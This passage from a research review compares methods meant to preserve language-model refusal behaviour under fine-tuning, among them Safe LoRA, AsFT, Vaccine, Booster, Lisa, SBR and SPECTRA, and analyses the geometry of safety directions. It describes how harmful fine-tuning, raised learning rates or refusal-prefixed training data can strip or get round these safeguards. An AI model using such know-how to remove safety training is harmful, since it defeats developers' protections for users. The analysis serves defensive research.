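This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that narrowness is the cause. Ordinary refusal training has no such subspace and collapsed about as quickly as HARC. The defences also differ in their losses, training data and number of training steps, any of which might affect how long they last. A better test would be to apply the same kind of loss to subspaces of increasing size and check whether the model withstands more harmful examples.

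The attack may also have needed unusually few examples. Its harmful answers came from the data that Chua and colleagues had used to compute HARC's directions. They had produced those answers by removing the refusal direction from a model and letting it respond, and a model probably needs few examples to learn answers that it would already write without that direction. Other harmful data might take longer to break HARC. Still, HARC did better than Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks but withstood less than half as many harmful examples, so success against jailbreaks is a poor guide to resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

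## How the methods compare on safety and task accuracy

Most published results for these defences come from the teams that invented them. Other teams have since tested several of the methods, usually as baselines for a new method of their own. In these tests, the defences generally still reduce harm, but often by less than their inventors reported and with a greater loss of task accuracy.

### Three head-to-head tests

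Du and colleagues compared ProCon with Safe LoRA, and Peng and colleagues compared CWAC with AsFT. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared Vaccine and Booster with a new method that holds the model's final hidden state in place on a few harmful prompts. It also tested SPPFT, which freezes the layers that seem most important for safety, and Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far between the two.

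| Test | Training | Harm | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, reasoning and dialogue (Du) | Plain fine-tuning | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| | SPPFT | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| | Safe LoRA | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, average of three harmless tasks (Peng) | Plain fine-tuning | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| | Lisa | 28.4% | 70.0% |
| | SPPFT | 24.5% | 70.3% |
| | AsFT | 18.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four tasks with 10% harmful data (Lu) | Plain fine-tuning | 70.7% | 78.1% |
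| | Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| | Booster | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| | Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5% |

Harm is measured by attack success in Du's test and by the harmful score in the other two, so its figures can only be compared within a test. Every defence in the table reduced harm and lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points.

In all three tests, the testers' own method was the safest. This may be partly because a team knows how to tune its own method and has less reason to tune the others.

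### Safe LoRA

In Du and colleagues' test, Safe LoRA kept about 64% of the task gain and reduced attack success by only a third. In Hsu and colleagues' original dialogue test on the same model, it kept about 95% of the gain and removed most of the harm.

Safe LoRA did better when Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to the training data. It cut attack success from 67.1% to 38.7%, while accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.4%. The two training sets are otherwise the same, so the smaller loss of accuracy may come from which matrices happened to fall below Safe LoRA's threshold. On the same data, SPPFT raised attack success to 76.2%.

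Djuhera and colleagues found a much smaller loss of task accuracy with Safe LoRA, at most 1.2 points on two Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, Safe LoRA cut unsafe answers from 27.8% to 10.2% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but only from 12.5% to 10.7% after fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. On two Qwen models, task accuracy rose slightly and unsafe answers fell by 3 to 7 points.

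The most careful test is in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, who had no competing method to promote. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on four harmless tasks with checkable answers, using several LoRA settings and up to five epochs. For each of the 16 combinations of model and task, they compared the most accurate version from plain LoRA with the most accurate from Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA gave fewer unsafe answers in ten combinations, more in four, and about the same number in two. On the Llama models, it never improved accuracy and lowered it by up to 8 points.

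Choosing the safest version instead could greatly reduce task accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it lowered unsafe answers from 3.2% to 2.5% and accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%, close to the 45.9% the model scored before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning did little damage to safety in many of these runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards. Safety usually got worse in the first epoch or two and then recovered, so a study that trained for only one epoch could find more damage than one that trained for five.

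### AsFT and the learning rate

In Peng and colleagues' main test, AsFT was the safest competing method on three of four models. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, where SPPFT had a harmful score of 19.7%, compared with 29.5% for AsFT.

AsFT was much less protective in Peng and colleagues' tests than in those of its inventors, Yang and colleagues. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 4.0% for Llama 2 on news classification in Yang's tests and 39.9% on sentiment labelling in Peng's. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues used full fine-tuning by default, while Yang and colleagues used LoRA.

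Peng and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they raised it to 0.0001, AsFT's harmful score climbed from 47% to 82%, about the same as the 80% for plain fine-tuning, and CWAC's rose from 35% to 68%. A customer who can choose the learning rate could therefore undo much of either defence without adding any harmful data. However, 0.0001 is an ordinary rate for LoRA (Du and colleagues used 0.0002), so it may do less damage with LoRA than in full fine-tuning.

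The accuracy figures for the competing methods are also rough. AsFT scored 40.4% on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B in the main comparison but 60.2% in the ablation runs. SPPFT with Llama 2 scored 38.3% and 57.1%, respectively.

### Vaccine, Booster and Lisa

Lu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, long enough to weaken many defences. Vaccine lowered the average harmful score by about 8 points, roughly in line with the 3 to 10 points in its original tests. The results count more against Booster, which did no better than Vaccine even though its developers had found it considerably safer.

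Lu and colleagues used the competing methods' published settings without retuning them for the new model and longer training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead reports a search over eight strengths for Vaccine's shift. The search selected 20, ten times the value of 2 used in Vaccine's own experiments, so Vaccine may well perform better when retuned than at its published settings.

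The results on Qwen2.5 7B are weaker evidence because Vaccine's harmful scores with 10%, 20% and 30% harmful data are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B. This is almost certainly a copying error.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports much better safety results for Vaccine and Booster on one model, Llama 3 8B. Vaccine cut the harmful score from 19.5% to 5.4%, and Booster cut it to 5.9%. Vaccine also reduced task accuracy from 41.2% to 23.2%, while Booster raised it slightly. These safety gains did not carry over reliably to other models. On Gemma 2 9B, Booster increased the harmful score from 26.1% to 29.0%, and on Qwen2 7B neither method made a clear difference.

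Lisa did better than Vaccine and Booster in both comparisons, but it may be a bad choice for customers who fine-tune on harmless data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) built *SafeTuneBed*, a shared toolkit for testing defences, and ran Lisa and Vaccine on Llama 2 7B Chat. After fine-tuning on harmless data, attack success reached 39% with Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine. With 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, attack success was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with both plain LoRA and Vaccine.

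### Why absolute numbers do not transfer

Du and colleagues report 32.2% accuracy for Llama 2 7B Chat after plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, while Peng and colleagues report 70.8% and Djuhera and colleagues report 27.4%. AsFT's 57.4% on the same task is 13 points below plain fine-tuning in Peng and colleagues' test, but it would be by far the best result in either of the other two papers.

Harm measurements also vary widely between papers. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 7B model on harmless sentiment data gave a harmful score of 1.3% in Huang and colleagues' experiments with Booster and 59.9% in Peng and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues did their own safety training and used LoRA, while Peng and colleagues applied full fine-tuning to Meta's chat model. A defence that ends at 10% could therefore be a large improvement in Peng and colleagues' setting but a failure in Huang and colleagues'.

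Few papers use set-ups similar enough for their results to be compared directly. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

How answers are scored can change the conclusion, even within one experiment. Du and colleagues searched answers for refusal phrases and also had GPT-4o rate their harmfulness from 1 to 5. On Llama 2, adding safety examples to ProCon's warm-up penalty lowered attack success by nearly 8 points, but the average harmfulness rating rose from 1.39 to 1.44. The examples may have taught the model to use more recognisable refusals without making its answers less harmful.

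Safety judges can also mislabel meaningless answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer safety prompts with single letters too. Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. The unsafe rate was 48.7% after plain LoRA and about 5% with Safe LoRA. Much of that apparent safety gain probably comes from Safe LoRA keeping the model able to write sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence alongside safety.

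Safety results also depend on the test prompts. When the same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the model became safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most experiments on Vaccine and Booster use harmful data from the same source to prepare the defence and to attack it. Lu and colleagues also drew the attacker's examples and the test prompts from one collection, although no example appeared in both.

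There is little safety to preserve if the aligned model is not safe before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral 7B Instruct from their experiments because it refused only 16% to 18% of plain harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues used the same version of Mistral, so their results on it are better evidence about adding safety than about preserving it.

### Easy tasks and missing tests

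Many papers measure task accuracy on sentiment or news classification, where the model only has to produce a label. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that these tasks hide much of the cost of a defence:

- On sentiment labelling with Llama 2, AsFT lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, Lisa by 1.1 and SPPFT by 1.6.
- On GSM8K, the losses were 13.5, 36.5 and 32.5 points.

The exact losses on GSM8K are uncertain because the competing methods' scores varied so much between runs, but AsFT and SPPFT also lost far more accuracy on GSM8K than on sentiment labelling in the ablation runs. A model can probably learn to choose between two familiar labels with a small change to its weights, but learning to write out a correct solution may need changes that the defence blocks. Reasoning tasks are therefore a better test of whether a customer would still get a useful model.

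None of the three direct comparisons measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest but left out the 250 safe ones, which are designed to test for over-refusal. Djuhera and colleagues tested general knowledge and instruction following, but a model can do well on both and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. This omission matters most for methods that train on refusals.

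Most of the models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose models of 1 to 8 billion because fine-tuning a small open model is a practical alternative to paying for a larger closed one. This is reasonable for many customers, but it doesn't show how the defences would perform on the larger models that some providers offer for fine-tuning. Larger models may be easier to score, since the two judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared agreed more closely as model size increased.

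### Practical costs

Safe LoRA is the easiest of these methods to try because it needs only the weights of the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart. AsFT needs the same pair but also adds a penalty during training.

A provider runs the extra passes in Vaccine and Booster only once per model. Booster also needs harmful prompts with harmful answers, which are more awkward to collect and store than the prompts alone. Du and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because customers usually cannot change how a developer aligns a model.

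CWAC requires a lot of setup because of its sparse autoencoder, but it then adds little time or memory to each fine-tuning job. On Llama 2 7B, each epoch took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42, and memory use rose from 44.2 to 46 GB. ProCon's warm-up and SafeGrad's second gradient need much less setup but make every customer's job considerably longer.

Peng and colleagues say that CWAC applies only to open models because it needs access to weights and hidden states. A company that hosts a closed model has the same access, so it could use CWAC or any of the other methods. Its customers, who lack that access, could only add safety examples to their own data.

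The compute needed for tuning is easy to overlook. The search that settled on a strength of 20 for Vaccine covered eight settings, and the search for Booster covered 16. Testing each setting requires preparing a model and then attacking it. Methods that repair a finished model take less compute to tune because the provider can try many thresholds on the same fine-tuned weights. Djuhera and colleagues found that the best threshold for SafeMERGE was 0.65 for Qwen2, 0.7 for Llama 2 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1, so a new model would need at least a short search.

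## Whether safety can be held in a few directions

Most of these constraints assume that refusal depends on a few directions that fine-tuning on an ordinary task doesn't need to change. If a task does need to change them, a projection or penalty can protect refusal only by interfering with learning the task. Recent tests mostly count against this assumption, although some of the conclusions drawn from them are stronger than the evidence supports.

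### Useful and harmful updates in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of weight space that matters for safety and for nothing else. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. As a candidate, they took the output directions that alignment training had changed most in each weight matrix. If the k strongest of these directions form the columns of U_k, the part of an update inside the candidate subspace is

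$$U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W$$

The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. They projected each update onto the alignment subspace and, as a control, onto random subspaces of equal size. With both datasets, the alignment subspace held about the same share of the update's squared length as the random ones did, so neither kind of update concentrates in the alignment directions.

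The projected updates did differ in their effects. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on GSM8K after maths training, and harmfulness is a judge's average rating from 1 to 5 after harmful training. Each cell gives results for the aligned model, the strongest quarter of alignment directions, a random quarter and the whole update, in that order.

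| Model | Accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 21% / 17% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.29 / 3.05 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 53% / 50% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.80 / 1.65 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 64% / 63% / 72% | 1.47 / 1.71 / 1.50 / 2.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 24% / 23% / 30% | 1.74 / 2.34 / 1.91 / 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 74% / 75% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.56 / 1.40 / 2.12 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are simply the ones where a weight change has the most effect, good or bad. This describes the two smallest models well, but on the three larger ones, these directions affected harmfulness more than maths accuracy. On Llama 2 7B, the strongest quarter of directions raised harmfulness by 0.60 and accuracy by 4 points, while a random quarter raised them by 0.17 and 3 points.

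Either way, the result raises doubts about Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update along these directions. It seems to conflict with the size-matched test by Lee and colleagues, where filtering an update through the alignment directions restored more refusal than shrinking it. Both results can be true because the controls differ. Shrinking, the control used by Lee and colleagues, leaves the direction of an update unchanged, while a random projection discards most of its output directions.

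Ponkshe and colleagues also tested the reverse operation, removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but accuracy more slowly, so targeting the alignment directions made the trade-off worse.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. On Qwen2.5 7B, training on the mixture raised harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96, but keeping 99% of the directions raised it only to 1.67, and keeping a random 99% gave almost the same figure. It is hard to see why discarding any 1% of the directions should remove nearly half the effect. Rounding might be responsible, since the models store weights at low precision and the updates were small.

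### What subspace overlap measures

The strongest alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with one another. For each update they took the output directions that hold a chosen share of its squared length, and measured how far two such sets coincide:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

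The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in each set. If two planes in a ten-dimensional space share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes would overlap by 0.2 on average.

If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap strongly, since one installs refusal and the other removes it. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates never had the highest overlap in any layer of any model. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that all kinds of training use the same set of directions, so a filter aimed at safety will also suppress ordinary learning.

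There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern. The maths and harmful updates may overlap simply because both started from the aligned model and used the same short training recipe. The alignment update started from the base model and came from a much longer process.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained their own models on answers labelled safe, to separate safety from the rest of alignment. In these models, the maths update overlapped most with the safety update. However, the safety training hardly made the models safe, and an update that produced so little refusal is a poor guide to which directions control refusal. Llama 2 7B still had a harmfulness rating of 3.54 after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version.

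The projections and overlaps also measure only output directions. Two updates that write to the same output directions in response to entirely different inputs would count as overlapping completely. The findings therefore apply directly to Safe LoRA and AsFT but much less to GuardSpace, which filters updates by the inputs that harmful prompts produce.

### Overlap in hidden states

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to hidden states, using 5,000 maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The hidden states for maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models more than those for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. They conclude that harmful and harmless prompts do not occupy distinct regions and that safety is not linearly separable.

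This doesn't follow, because two groups of points can span the same directions and still be in different places. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the harmful prompts were at (4, 7) and (6, 5) and the harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so their overlap is 1. But the harmful prompts project onto the refusal direction at 8 and 7.6, and the harmless ones at 3 and 2.6, so the two groups are easy to separate along it.

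Real models show the same kind of separation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, then removed the model's refusal by harmful fine-tuning. On new prompts, the unchanged classifier gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the layer and training run. A classifier given only the words scored 81% on the same measure, so vocabulary accounts for some of this result. Base models that had never had safety training distinguished the prompts nearly as well as aligned ones, so a model can represent harmfulness without tending to refuse.

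### How training can curve into sensitive directions

Even if a few directions do control safety, fine-tuning that avoids them at first may not keep avoiding them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training follows a curve that can bend into those directions. This would explain why harmless fine-tuning can damage safety, even though an unrelated update in a high-dimensional space should be nearly at right angles to any small set of sensitive directions, as random vectors are.

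They measure safety by the probability the model gives to ideal answers. If Δθ is a small change in all the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's answers are to movement in each direction. Three conditions together make up what Springer and colleagues call the alignment instability condition:

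1. F has a few large eigenvalues, so safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions.
2. The task gradient at the start of fine-tuning is almost at right angles to those directions.
3. As the weights move, the task gradient turns towards them. The number γ measures how strongly it turns, weighted by how sensitive safety is to the result.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, that both start at 0. The task loss is −x(1 + y), and the safety loss is y². At first, changing y has no effect on the task loss because x is 0, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the task loss, so training starts to move y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/4. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

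In general, if g is the initial task gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, the weights move by

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second can still cause movement into them. This movement grows with t², and the safety loss grows with the square of the movement. The result is the fourth-power law, in which damage is proportional to γ²t⁴. A task whose gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start does damage proportional to t², which is larger early on. A fourth-power curve stays almost flat and then climbs steeply, and Springer and colleagues give this as the reason safety can seem to fail suddenly.

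The mechanism is plausible, but the proof of the law has a gap. The lower bound on the damage has the form

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{8}\,t^4 - C\,t^3$$

where C is a constant. The law is supposed to describe early training, but when t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴. With t at 0.1 and both coefficients set to 1, the bound is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and guarantees nothing.

The three conditions also don't make damage inevitable, contrary to what Springer and colleagues claim, because the safe region can curve along with the training path. Suppose the safety loss in the example is (y − x²/2)² instead of y². The conditions at the starting point are the same, but the path now runs along the bottom of a valley, and the damage grows only with the eighth power of t. An appendix to Springer and colleagues' paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate, but it assumes that the turning of the gradient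 outweighs this rotation.

Springer and colleagues also apply the argument to null-space projection in general, including GuardSpace. A projection applied only to the first step would fail, but GuardSpace filters the adapter throughout training. In the example, this would remove all movement in y, including the part due to curvature. An exact null-space constraint on every trained matrix protects the recorded prompts whatever path the weights take. Curvature is a problem for approximate filters and for prompts the defender didn't record. SafeGrad is less vulnerable to curvature because it recomputes the safety gradient at every step.

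### How far experiments support the theory

Springer and colleagues estimated F for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 random coordinates. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires. The small sample partly explains this, since a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

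They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each finished update, using the safety loss formula without the factor of ½. The table shows a judge's average harmfulness rating for Llama.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
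| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the openly harmful data and both kinds of bad advice, and low for the three ordinary datasets. It did not clearly pick out the selected Alpaca examples, although they raised harmfulness to 3.70. This is a serious exception because the theory is meant to explain how harmless data can break safety, and these examples are harmless in content, unlike the bad medical advice.

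With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Two LoRA runs on Llama left the model's harmfulness essentially unchanged, so fine-tuning does not always degrade safety in practice.

The score measures only where an update ended up, so a high score could result from a curved path or from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues did not calculate the curvature term, which takes too much compute for models of this size, and did not plot harm against training time. So their experiments offer some support for the idea of sensitive directions but don't test the curving mechanism or the fourth-power law.

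### Why a small total distance is not enough

If nobody can identify the right directions, a defender might limit how far the weights move in any direction. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising its distance from the aligned weights. Between training steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell slightly from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had moved to a point that was much less safe but about as far from the aligned model.

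A tighter limit would not be practical. Ordinary training on 500 sentiment examples moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit strict enough to stop the attack would also prevent the model from learning even an easy task in the usual way. In Yang and colleagues' measurements for AsFT, models tolerated far more movement along the alignment direction than along a harmful one, which already suggested that distance alone is a poor guide to safety.

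Embedding drift predicted the loss of safety no better. Lu and colleagues penalised the distance that hidden states moved, across all layers, and again trained on harmful data. Average drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training on the sentiment task caused more drift. These results undermine Vaccine's explanation that growing drift causes refusal to break down. They do not directly test Vaccine's method, which trains the model to tolerate drift without restricting later drift.

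In a third test, Lu and colleagues confined each update to a random direction. They used LoRA at rank 1, where the update to a matrix is

$$\Delta W = BA^{\top}$$

Lu and colleagues drew the vector A at random and froze it, so that training could change only B. The harmful score rose above 65 in all eight trials. The eight updates were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.01. They conclude that harmful directions exist throughout weight space and that blocking a few of them is hopeless.

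That conclusion is too broad, because these updates were random only on the input side. A determines which inputs an update responds to, but B could still be trained to point in any output direction. The similarity between two updates is the similarity between their A vectors multiplied by the similarity between their B vectors. Random A vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the updates would be too, even if every B were identical. All eight may therefore have pushed hidden states against the same refusal direction, a shift that ProCon could have penalised.

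A null-space filter could also have blocked them. Suppose the recorded harmful inputs are multiples of (1, 2), as in the earlier example, and the random A is (3, 1). On the input (1, 2), the update adds 5B to the output, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The filter changes A to (2, −1), so the update adds nothing on that input, whatever B is.

These tests show that limiting how far an update moves the weights or hidden states overall does not ensure safety, and that blocking one known harmful update does not necessarily stop others. They don't rule out constraining how an update changes the model's handling of harmful prompts, which is the kind of defence Lu and colleagues propose.

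### Safety Bottleneck Regularization

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) is the method that Lu and colleagues compared with Vaccine and Booster. They chose to hold the final hidden state in place because everything the model computes has to pass through it before becoming text. If h is the final hidden state and w_t is a fixed vector for token t, the score for choosing that token next is

$$h^{\top}w_t$$

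Fine-tuning can rearrange the earlier layers in many ways, but if h stays the same, so do the scores.

Before training, SBR runs the aligned model on a set X of harmful prompts, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each prompt. During fine-tuning it penalises any movement away from these stored states:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x'\in X}\lVert h_\theta(x') - h_{\text{ref}}(x')\rVert^2$$

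Here h_θ(x′) is the current state for anchor x′ and h_ref(x′) is the stored one. If a stored state is (4, 7) and the current state is (4, 5), that anchor adds 4 to the sum. Unlike ProCon's penalty, this one applies to movement in every direction.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, SBR with eight anchors and λ set to 50 did far better than the competing defences. Across four tasks with 10% harmful data, its average harmful score was 5.7, compared with 70.7 for plain fine-tuning, while average task accuracy was nearly the same (78.2% and 78.1%). With 30% harmful data in the sentiment task, SBR's harmful score was still low, at 7.3. Using eight anchors added only about 7% overhead to training.

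A single anchor also reduced the harmful score on the sentiment task from 67.8 to about 6, and the result held across three random choices of anchor. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured how far other prompts lay from the anchor "How to make a homemade bomb?" in the final hidden state. The average squared distance was about 2.5 for harmful prompts and 6.8 for harmless ones, so holding one harmful prompt in place may also hold other harmful prompts near it.

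The harmless prompts in that measurement were all sentiment-labelling tasks, which have little in common with a question about bombs. Safe questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test because they might lie close to the anchor, and SBR could then preserve or even spread refusals that the customer wants to remove. Lu and colleagues did not report over-refusal, but the SBR model did about as well on a set of general instructions as a model with plain fine-tuning, so it hadn't started refusing everything.

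Anchoring an earlier layer did not keep the model safe. The harmful score was 76.8 with the anchor at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, compared with 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues explain that the layers above the anchor can still change, so they can produce a harmful answer even from an unchanged hidden state. This fits the improvement with depth, since a later anchor leaves fewer layers free to change.

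The penalty's strength also matters. SBR protected the model poorly when λ was 5 or less, and the earlier stress test on embedding drift used a weight of only 0.5. A much stronger penalty on drift might have done better in that test, though the two weights may not be directly comparable.

### Whether one final state can govern a whole answer

The anchored state determines only the first token of the answer. SBR doesn't constrain the new hidden states the model computes for later tokens. Those states also depend, through attention, on what earlier layers computed for the prompt, and fine-tuning can change those layers. A model could therefore match every anchor exactly, begin with the same token as before fine-tuning, and still give a harmful answer.

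The first token strongly influences the rest of the response. An answer that starts with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, and Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens. The anchor also constrains later tokens indirectly, because the same weights produce every hidden state. Fine-tuning that has to keep the opening of a refusal may well keep some of the rest. The low harmful scores are good evidence that this was enough in Lu and colleagues' experiments, because the classifier judged whole responses.

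In those experiments, the model always wrote the opening of its own answer, and the harmful training data consisted of ordinary compliant answers. The protection could be much weaker if a user supplied the first words of the answer, or if someone who knew about the anchor wrote training answers that opened with a refusal and then complied. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR does not defend against jailbreaks. A natural extension would be to anchor the hidden states along a whole recorded refusal, but this would take more compute and still cover only the recorded wording.

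SBR fixes all 4,096 coordinates of the final hidden state on a few prompts, whereas a refusal-direction penalty fixes one coordinate per layer. SBR's success is therefore also not evidence that safety lies in a few directions.

### Restoring the original refusal direction

If all the damage from fine-tuning lay in one direction, restoring the original direction should repair the model. Two groups tried this and got very different results.

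*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* repairs the weights with a method called SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction r from the original aligned model and uses it to change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned one. The simplest version is

$$W' = W + \alpha\,rr^{\top}W$$

This amplifies the existing component of the matrix's output along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5, an output of (1, 3) has a projection of 3, which the repair raises to 4.5. An output with a projection of zero stays the same, and one with a negative projection moves further from refusal. The full version applies the amplification only to the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts.

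The main test used a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string to each request, succeeded 31% of the time before the repair. The simple version reduced this to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction at the same layer reduced it only to 25%.

The full version reduced GCG attack success to 6% and compliance with harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6%. Scores on two medical tests did not change, and refusals of everyday instructions rose by 0.2 percentage points. GCG attack success fell less for Llama 2 models fine-tuned on law (from 66% to 43%) and finance (from 62% to 47%).

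However, the medical model wasn't badly damaged. Before the repair, it still refused every plain harmful request, and its layers wrote about three quarters as much along the refusal direction as the original model's did. Amplification works well in such cases because most of the signal remains.

Lee and colleagues attempted the harder repair of restoring refusal in a Llama 3.1 8B model that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning. They added the original refusal direction back to its hidden states, trying different ranges of layers, four strengths and two ways of adding it. The best setting restored refusal to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. One setting on Qwen2.5 14B almost fully restored refusal but, as mentioned earlier, it also made the model refuse most harmless prompts.

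They then looked for what the single direction was missing. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire hidden state with the original model's, for the prompt and for every token of the answer. This is a diagnostic test rather than a usable defence, because it requires running the original model alongside the damaged one. They also tried restoring only the strongest direction of the difference between the two models' hidden states, and separately restoring everything except that direction. The table shows how often the models refused 40 harmful prompts.

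| Model and layer | Whole state | Strongest direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (attention matrices only), layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (attention matrices only), layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 13B, layer 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
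| OLMo 2 13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first column shows that the later layers could still produce refusals if they received the right hidden state, even though fine-tuning had also changed their weights. A single direction carried nearly all of what they needed on OLMo 2, but not on Llama. In the attention-only runs, neither the strongest direction nor everything else restored much refusal alone, so the model needed both.

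The SPECTRA and Llama 3.1 results are compatible because they involve different models, training data, amounts of damage and ways of restoring the direction. Together they suggest that one direction can strengthen refusal that fine-tuning has weakened but often can't rebuild refusal that harmful training has removed. The contrast between Llama and OLMo also suggests that the number of directions a defender must protect depends on the model, so a constraint that works on one model may leave out much of what matters in another.

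## What happens when the fine-tuner knows the constraint

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place when fine-tuning a model to remove refusal. How much that knowledge helps depends mainly on who runs the training.

### Who controls the training

With open weights, the attacker runs the training and can leave out any penalty, projector or repair. Zhang and colleagues built GuardSpace's projector into the adapter, but someone with the original weights can train an ordinary adapter instead. Only changes the developer makes before release can still have an effect.

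With hosted fine-tuning, the provider applies the constraint and the attacker can't remove it. *Antibody* assumes the provider controls the whole process and the user supplies only the dataset. A service may also let customers choose the learning rate or how long to train, which gives an attacker more options.

| When the defence acts | Methods | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
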